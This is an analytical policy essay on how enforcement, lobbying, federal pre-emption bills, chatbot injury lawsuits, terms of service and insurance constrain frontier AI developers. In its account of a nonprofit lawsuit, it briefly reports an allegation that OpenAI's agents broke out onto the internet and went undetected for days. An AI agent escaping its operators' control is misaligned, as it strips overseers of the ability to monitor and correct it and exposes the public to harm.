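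The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can if the company later breaks an FTC order, and those fines can be large. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order, about 9% of its revenue the year before. That is three times the percentage the EU's AI Act allows, and Facebook was about as dominant in its market as any AI developer is today. But enforcement was slow, with the penalty coming seven years after the order.

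State attorneys general have been more active. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies in a joint letter that they would answer for knowingly harming children. In December, attorneys general sent a second joint letter to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, demanding safeguards against chatbots that encourage users' delusions. States acting together can match a large company's resources better than any one state could.

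Two early state lawsuits over chatbots targeted smaller companies. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI assistant, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Both companies' products are especially popular with teenagers, which is reason enough to begin with them, and two cases are too few to show that states sue smaller companies but only send letters to the largest ones.

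### Could a harsh penalty become unthinkable?

Prosecutors spared KPMG and HSBC partly because they feared harming others. AI developers now have financial ties that could lead prosecutors to spare them too. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If a penalty stopped the company's growth, it might be unable to pay the suppliers building data centres to serve it.

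Some of those suppliers are building with borrowed money. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that stress in one part of the system could spread more easily to others. Developers that spend their investors' money on those investors' cloud services are an example of circular financing. If a regulator wanted to take a leading developer's main models offline for six months, the finance ministry would probably object before it could do so.

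As with HSBC, this fear comes more from size and financial ties than from concentration. If ten AI developers each owed $90 billion to the same few cloud companies, regulators could punish any one of them more easily, but a rule that hurt all ten would be just as frightening. Concentration worsens the problem mainly by leaving fewer companies to take over a punished developer's customers.

The June order is some evidence against the fear. A government took a leading developer's best models away for almost three weeks, and neither the company nor the financial system suffered visible lasting damage. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, which began the day Fable returned, was still about 47% higher than in the second. But this was an easy test, because the models were three days old, so few businesses could have come to depend on them, and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8.

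Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their tools call the suspended models and to prepare to reroute them, which suggests that many didn't know. Regulators could require hospitals, banks and government agencies to do this in advance and to keep a second supplier ready, so that an order against one developer wouldn't cut off essential services. A regulator could also forbid a developer to release new models or take on new customers. Such a ban would badly hurt a company racing its competitors, but current customers would keep the service they already had.

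## What lobbying and rule-making show

California and New York both cut the maximum fines in their frontier AI laws to a tenth of what earlier versions had allowed. Companies that might have to pay such fines have a reason to lobby against them, and economists have long argued that an industry with few firms lobbies more effectively than one with many.

The classic explanation is in Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Suppose a proposed law would cost AI developers $600 million in total, and a $10 million lobbying campaign would make it ten percentage points less likely to pass. The campaign is worth $60 million to the industry. If there are three equal firms, each gains $20 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign if the others refused. With thirty equal firms, each gains $2 million, so none would pay for it alone, and each would rather let the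 others pay because it benefits from the law's defeat either way. A firm would pay for the whole campaign only if there were fewer than six firms. The people the law would protect have even less reason to fund the other side, because there are millions of them and each has little at stake.

Olson's argument is about benefits that a whole industry shares, so it predicts lobbying for weak rules. George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argued that established firms also use the state to keep newcomers out, which can mean lobbying for strict rules. A safety rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would take a quarter of the revenue of a startup with $20 million in annual sales, while Anthropic took in $5 million every 39 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

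A weak law and a strict one can both count as regulatory capture, so a careless critic can cite either as proof of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which covers any process through which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, a company that persuades a legislature to regulate it more strictly has captured the legislature. A more useful question is whether the rules suit the companies at the public's expense.

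### What AI companies spend on politics

Companies that lobby the US government must disclose every quarter how much they spend. The first-quarter figures below come from *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The last column repeats Menlo Ventures' estimates of what businesses spend on access to models.

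| Company | Lobbying, first quarter of 2026 | Lobbying, second quarter of 2026 | Share of API spending, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | at most 5% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $4.1 million | $3.57 million | 9% |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $2.69 million | at most 5% |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | nearly $2 million | 55% |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | 31% |

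Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86% of API spending but accounted for about a fifth of these five companies' lobbying spending in the second quarter. Meta spent about three times as much as Anthropic and five times as much as OpenAI, though its lobbyists also worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy. Lobbying budgets seem to depend much more on the size of a company's whole business than on its position in frontier AI, so doubling the number of frontier developers might not change the lobbying much.

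The AI specialists are catching up in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta's spending barely changed over the same year, rising from $5.8 million (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

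These sums are small for the companies involved. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying cost about 23 minutes of that quarter's revenue. The money still pays for a large lobbying presence. Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, paid 324 lobbyists that quarter, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day*. That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress.

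Election spending is much larger. Most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By April 2026 the technology industry had given them more than $190 million for that year's elections, by Tech Oversight's count. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

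Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that favours AI regulation, according to Earle's (2026) New York Post article, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. That is more than eleven times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. The money put Anthropic in direct conflict with another frontier developer. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress with the help of about $10 million from groups affiliated with Anthropic. Leading the Future, a super PAC with links to OpenAI, campaigned against him, and he lost to another Democrat. One race isn't enough to tell whether the money decided the result, but the opposing campaigns show that frontier developers don't always lobby as a bloc.

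### Influence that spending figures miss

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academic research and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

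Agenda-setting includes steering debate toward some problems and away from others, and supplying the standards that regulators later adopt. California's law may be an example, since it punishes large developers for breaking safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Companies don't need to lobby against a strict standard if the law lets each of them choose its own.

The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasises some goals, which is closer to Olson's prediction than to Stigler's. But the 17 interviews show only what well-informed people suspected in 2024, and the counts don't measure how often each channel worked.

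In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued 249 instances of what they consider capture mechanisms. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the arguments they found most often were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. These too are arguments for weaker rules. But a catalogue of methods doesn't show how often companies lose, and they have lost badly in Congress.

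### The fight over state laws

Much of the industry has most wanted federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May 2025 that "one federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025. Senators voted 99 to 1 to strip pre-emption from a budget bill, and in December party leaders left it out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). The December proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without creating any federal rules to replace them. The White House's AI adviser and a coalition of technology companies had supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

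On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while leaving them free to regulate how people use and deploy the models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that these developers would also have faced audits twice a year.

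Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The law firm DLA Piper also concluded, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that the draft could override all three state laws.

Two industry groups responded favorably to the draft bill. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, called it credible and substantive, and TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the prospect of national rules instead of a patchwork. NetChoice, another industry group, attacked what it called an aggressive auditing regime, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Two union presidents called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption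 a "non-starter". The consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the government would have enough staff to enforce the rules.

Safety groups liked parts of the draft but objected to the freeze. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group and others also feared that the freeze would apply more broadly than its wording suggested. If a state required chatbots to respond safely to suicidal teenagers, for example, the rule would govern a product in use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply and could argue in court that the state was regulating development.

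### What the draft became

On July 23 the same six sponsors, three from each party, introduced a narrower bill called the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its main duties:

| Which developers | What they must do |
|---|---|
| All that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
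| Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Also retain a licensed outside body that continuously assesses their catastrophic risks |

In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The draft had a three-year freeze, but the summary gives no end date for this ban. States would keep their general laws and their laws protecting minors, which matter more for the harms that have reached the courts so far.

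The FRONTIER Act would expose companies to larger fines than the state laws it would displace. The developer in the earlier example saved $10 million by skipping a month of testing and risked a $1 million fine in California. The Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the government counted each day of the skipped month, the fine could reach $30 million, and the test would be worth doing once the chance of a full fine exceeded one third. Pre-emption can therefore strengthen current rules, even though it prevents states from adopting stricter ones later.

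The bill also regulates emergency shutdowns like the one Anthropic faced in June. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous model, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Anthropic had asked for a statutory procedure. The bill's outside assessments resemble what Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, and its single national standard resembles what Altman requested. These similarities make it easy to read the bill as either a capture of Congress or a reasonable compromise, but they don't show that either company wrote it.

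Two details of the bill would make regulatory capture easier. Very large developers would choose and pay their own assessors, although government auditors would report every year on whether the assessors were independent. A single Commerce Department official could also raise the thresholds for coverage, which would release companies from their duties, so companies that now have to lobby in many state capitals would have one office to persuade.

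The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and its LegiScan record listed no further action as of early September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

### Evidence that fits the theory badly

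AI companies lost a Senate vote by 99 to 1 in 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded, roughly, from that year's events that a few rich companies cannot dictate the rules. The sponsors of the 2026 bill also had to add duties that earlier proposals had left out, which supports that conclusion. But passing a law is much harder than blocking one, and a company that wants no federal safety rules at all only needs Congress to do nothing.

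The developers' disagreement is a bigger problem for Olson's argument, which assumes that the firms want the same thing. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Concentration may have helped it act against its rivals' wishes, since a company in a market of thirty small developers could hardly have spent $40 million on a campaign that most of its rivals opposed. But supporters of regulation now rely partly on money from a company they want to regulate.

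Stigler's version doesn't easily explain why the thresholds in the state laws and the federal bill put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, since this seems a poor way to protect them from competition. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, lighter rules for newcomers help them win customers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. It gives at least as much weight to the risk that other interests threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, could try to capture a central regulator.

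### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic's campaign is a disguised attempt to shut out its rivals. James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't directly answer this charge in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he bases his case for regulation on AI's dangers. He writes that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because detailed rules written too early would have created pointless compliance work. He argues that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since shown that the risks are real. He now wants rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory outside testing of powerful models and a government power to block or reverse their release.

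Part of the essay is relevant to the accusation. Amodei would limit the blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism, and warns that companies have at times grown powerful enough to capture the state. A critic can accept all this and still object that Anthropic has too much say in designing a test its competitors must pass.

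Complaints on behalf of smaller developers have been less convincing. NetChoice said the June draft's audits could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets, but those audits applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, presented it as a way to spare startups "unnecessary federal red tape", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Small companies that build applications on other developers' models would have almost nothing to comply with.

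The charge is stronger against Amodei's own proposal, which applies based on the computing power used to train a model, not on revenue. A well-funded newcomer would have to pass the tests before it had sold anything. If testing cost $5 million, it would add only 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run. A delay could hurt the newcomer more than the fee, because an established developer would still have sales from its older models while it waited.

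Open-weight developers might suffer most. Nobody can recall their models after release, so a cautious regulator would demand more evidence before approving them. Anthropic would benefit because cheap open models compete with its own. But the safety concern is real, and a regulator with no interest in Anthropic's profits might impose the same rule.

### Telling capture from sincere support

A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it, so its motives may never be clear. How it acts on the rule is more informative, especially when the rule burdens it more than its rivals. By this standard, Anthropic's support for the state laws is only weak evidence of sincerity, because the laws burden it and spare smaller firms, but their fines are trivial for a company of its size.

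Anthropic's reaction to the June shutdown is better evidence. Although the order spared its competitors, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models. A future law that delayed a profitable Claude model while a rival's went on sale would be a harder test.

Support from people with nothing to gain also helps, but their independence can be hard to judge. Carson, who led opposition to the June draft's freeze on state laws, is among those Amodei thanks for comments on his essay. This is not improper, and companies and advocates who share a goal naturally talk. But a policymaker who hears the same proposal from both may not be hearing two independent opinions.

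US lobbying reports list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or what wording it wanted. A company could praise a safety law in public while its lobbyists worked privately to cut the fines or raise the thresholds. Congress could require companies to publish every amendment they propose, which would let anyone compare those proposals with the companies' public statements.

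## What lawsuits, contracts and insurance show

A company that is sued has to hand over internal documents relevant to the case, so lawsuits are one of the few ways for outsiders to learn how carefully a developer tested a model. But they are slow. The first American suit over a death linked to an AI chatbot was filed in October 2024, and no injury case against a frontier developer appears to have reached a verdict.

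### The injury cases so far

Megan Garcia filed that first suit in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot. Garcia sued the startup that made it, Character Technologies, as well as the company's two founders and Google. Both founders had worked at Google, which later rehired them, as Nolan notes in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

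The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway replied that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", according to Futurism. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the product liability claims go ahead, including those against Google. She was willing to treat the app as a product where Garcia's complaint was about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In July she refused the defendants an early appeal, according to the National Law Review.

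JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties settled in January 2026. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The settlements spared the families a trial, but they also meant that no appeal court decided whether a chatbot is a product, so other judges are free to disagree with Conway. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have usually treated software as a service, which would put it outside strict product liability.

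The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its systems detected how serious his conversations had become and did not stop them. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI released a dangerous version of ChatGPT early "to try to win the AI race". OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

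In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) put the Raine case and 11 others into one coordinated proceeding. By December 1, the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families do not yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

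| Case | Alleged harm | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide of a 14-year-old user | Settled, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Suicide of a 16-year-old user | In the coordinated proceeding, no trial yet |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI | A user killed his mother | In the coordinated proceeding, no trial yet |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | The same user's suicide | Federal judge refused to pause it, April 2026 |
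| Florida State University shooting | A user killed a stranger | OpenAI asked for dismissal, September 2026 |
| Class action against Grok's developer | Sexual deepfakes of women | Judge refused to pause or move it, September 2026 |
| Gavalas v. Google | Suicide of a Gemini user | Pending in 2026 |

The bank in the third case represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that her heirs also sued Microsoft. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* is the source for the deepfake case, and AI Law Wiki lists the Gavalas suit. At least three of the five companies named in the November suit described below already face claims over injury to a person: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok.

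### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that the product was defective or the developer careless, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

A developer's duty of care is hardest to establish when the people harmed are third parties. Law360 reported that OpenAI argues it had no duty to warn anyone in the Florida shooting case. A developer's size can help the claimant, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can hardly argue that a crisis was unforeseeable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week.

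But courts have also limited a supplier's duty because so many people depended on it. Con Edison, New York City's monopoly electricity supplier, was found grossly negligent in the city's 1977 blackout. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on the dark stairs of his building during the blackout. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that Con Edison owed him no duty on the stairs, because his landlord was the customer for that part of the building. The judges wanted to keep liability manageable. A developer whose model fails in thousands of businesses at once could make the same argument against claims by those businesses' customers.

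The next question is whether the product was defective or the developer careless. Courts look at what other companies in the industry do, and when there are only three leaders, all three may be equally lax. Following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. Still, it is easier to prove that a precaution is feasible if another developer already takes it, and that is less likely when there are fewer developers. The problem is smaller in California, where most of these suits are, because once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

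The standard for judging an AI product sometimes comes from another profession. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who say that ChatGPT planned how their daughter should come off her anti-seizure medicine, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. A court can compare the alleged advice with what a competent doctor would have advised, regardless of how many AI companies there are.

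OpenAI's defence in the Raine case centres on causation. Having few developers doesn't make causation easier to settle, because nobody in the chatbot cases disputes which model the user talked to. The parties dispute how the conversations affected Raine, and chat records give courts unusually full evidence on that. According to OpenAI (2025), the company submitted Raine's transcripts under seal, and his family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

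When a user harms someone else, the chain of causation is longer. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* recounts the allegation that ChatGPT told Stein-Erik Soelberg his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. He killed her and then himself. His mother's case and his own rest on the same conversations but raise different questions about causation, and the federal judge doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

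Damage is easy to show after a death but harder to show after a purely financial loss. American courts often refuse to compensate people who had no contract with the defendant for lost income unless someone was hurt or property was damaged. A shop that lost a weekend's sales because its supplier's AI agent failed might get nothing from the agent's developer, regardless of how many developers are in the market.

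### One defendant, many claimants

Concentration has helped the families in a practical way. Lawyers for seven of them asked for the cases to be coordinated, arguing that all involved the same company, product and even product version, so one round of document requests and expert testimony could serve them all. If each death had involved a different startup's chatbot, every family would have had to pay for its own round.

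Coordination also has drawbacks for plaintiffs. OpenAI supported it, while the Raines and the Adams estate opposed it. The court paused all 12 cases, including Raine, the earliest filed, until a coordinating judge took over. A ruling against the plaintiffs on a shared question could also defeat many claims at once.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in 1974 why "repeat players", parties that are often in court, tend to do better than those who appear once. A repeat defendant can settle its weakest cases and take its strongest to judgment, so that the precedents favour it. A company that serves half the market will be sued often enough to do this. But the claimants' lawyers are repeat players too. Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with other firms before it added four in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at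 OpenAI* (2026).

Companies have changed their products after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines filed. Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while the Garcia case was pending. The timing suggests that the suits contributed, though the FTC and 44 attorneys general were also pressing both companies in those months. Both companies acted before a verdict, so the prospect of a trial and the publicity around it may influence companies more than damages do.

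### States and nonprofits ask for more than money

States first sued smaller chatbot companies but have since turned to the largest. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. Iowa also objects to how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

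A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation, because a state can win by showing that the company misled people, without having to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Penalties can also grow with the number of users. Arizona allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer fraud law, so if a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. Judges rarely go that far, but California's limit for breaking a safety framework is only $1 million.

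The states also want court orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The spokesperson added that policy should cover the whole industry, not one company. This position is self-serving, but the race models support it, because an order against one developer lets its rivals go ahead.

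On November 12, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a San Francisco court to stop the five developers from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with OpenAI's agents breaking out onto the internet in July, which the company discovered only days later. It then describes incidents involving an Australian health database, a university library and the Philadelphia police.

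The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them, but doesn't provide damages. Since 2004 private claimants have had to show that they lost money or property, so the defendants will probably argue first that these groups have no right to sue. Even if the groups can sue, a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry under a general statute while Congress is considering a more specific one.

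If the suit succeeded, it could work because the market is concentrated. An order against five companies would cover nearly all American frontier development and come close to the common limit in Gan's race model, under which all labs slow down together. It would not bind Chinese developers of open-weight models, who are only months behind.

### A settlement large enough to feel

In the largest payment so far, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, not for any injury caused by its products. A judge gave preliminary approval that September, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). Final approval came in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

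Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equaled about 99 days of revenue when the company agreed to it, based on revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, it equaled eight days. Anthropic had also raised $13 billion from investors shortly before the settlement. A large developer can pay such a sum and continue operating, but a small one in the same position would have gone bankrupt.

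The threat behind the settlement was much bigger. US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work without proof of what the owner lost, and the settlement covered about 480,000 works:

480,000 × $750 = $360 million

480,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion

Anthropic paid authors about $3,000 a work. The authors had three advantages that injured people usually lack: a fixed minimum award, a single class action and no need to show individual loss. If all 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI ended in payments of $30 million each, the total would be $990 million, less than Anthropic paid for all the works combined.

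The settlement gave developers a reason to buy the books they train on but little reason to change their conduct otherwise, because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

### Terms of service

Contracts can cut a developer's liability before anything goes wrong. These were the main terms of the three leaders in 2025:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
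| Limit for consumers (whichever is higher) | 12 months' payments or $100 | 6 months' payments or $100 | 12 months' payments or $200 |
| Where consumers must bring disputes | Arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County |
| Limit for business customers | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Copyright indemnity for businesses | Announced November 2023 | Announced December 2023 | Announced October 2023 |

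Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. A business that spent $2,000 a month and lost its customer database could recover at most $24,000. Courts don't always enforce such limits, particularly when someone has been physically hurt. The limits also don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the widow in Florida and the women in the Grok deepfakes.

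Arbitration clauses matter most for small losses. If a fault costs a million users $50 each, the total is $50 million, but hardly anyone will start a private arbitration over $50, and OpenAI's terms rule out class actions. But in September 2026 a judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration in an antitrust case, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

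The copyright indemnities are the best test of whether rivalry improves these terms. They are promises to cover a customer's costs if a third party sues the customer over what a model produced. In 2023 businesses worried that artists and publishers might sue them for using AI. Microsoft promised in September to protect customers of its Copilot products. Three leading developers matched that offer in under four months: Google in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December.

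That looks like competition working, although a monopolist might have made the same promise to win over hesitant buyers. Conditions also favoured competition, because corporate lawyers knew about the risk and asked about it, and the promise cost little as long as few customers were sued. Nothing similar happened for consumers or for physical injury, where the three companies' terms are nearly the same and switching between them gains a customer at most $120 of cover.

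More competitors might not lead to better contract terms for consumers. In a 2008 study of 647 software licences, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that companies in concentrated markets, or with large market shares, offered terms much like everyone else's. A later study that she wrote with Yannis Bakos and David Trossen suggests a reason. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence, so sellers had little reason to compete on its terms. Legislators who want better terms for consumers will probably have to require them.

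### When nobody knows whose model it was

If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, destroys the records and disappears, the victims may be sure that the criminal used a model but unable to tell which one. Ordinary law would then give them no claim against any developer.

California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had prescribed a drug called DES to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and Judith Sindell couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court ruled that she could sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each maker would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother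 took.

If a $100 million loss were divided in proportion to shares of API spending from September 2026, Anthropic would pay $55 million, OpenAI $31 million and Google $9 million. The victims could recover 95% of their loss by suing only these three firms. In a market of thirty equal firms, they would have to sue 29 to recover as much.

Concentration would also make the rule better at preventing harm. Suppose Anthropic's models cause $55 million of that $100 million in harm, and it takes a precaution that halves its part. Total harm falls by $27.5 million, but Anthropic still pays 55% of the rest, so it saves only about $15 million and the other developers save the remainder. A firm with 3% of the market would keep only 3% of the savings from its own precautions.

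Applying *Sindell* to AI faces serious obstacles, however. Every DES pill was equally dangerous, whereas AI models differ in what they refuse to do, so market share is a poor guide to who caused the harm. A careful developer would pay for harm caused by a careless one. The court would also have to choose a market, and ChatGPT's share ranges from 46% to over 81% across the measures of consumer use given earlier. Developers of open-weight models may be abroad and hard to sue. Many courts have refused to extend *Sindell* even to other drugs and materials. *Sindell* could fit a case in which several models had the same known flaw, such as vulnerability to the same jailbreak, and the records were lost through no fault of the victim.

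### What insurers can and cannot do

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when this incentive outweighs moral hazard, the tendency of an insured company to take less care because someone else will pay. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer.

Trout's test has two steps. First, there must be a problem for insurance to correct, such as a developer that could not pay for the harm it might cause, a race for market share, or founders who are too optimistic. Second, the insurer must be able to make the developers it covers more careful, by inspecting them, charging careless ones more, leaving part of each loss with them, or refusing to cover them. Trout expects insurance to help little with small accidents that hurt a developer's customers,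 because the market already punishes those, and to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

Insurers find it hard to set prices when they have few customers. A car insurer with a million drivers discovers within months if its premiums are far too low, but an insurer of three AI developers might not find out for a decade. If each developer had a 1% chance a year of a $1 billion accident, a fair premium would be $10 million a year each, before the insurer's costs, and there would be a 74% chance of a decade without a claim. If the true risk were 3%, there would still be a 40% chance of a decade without a claim, and the insurer might go on charging a third of what it should.

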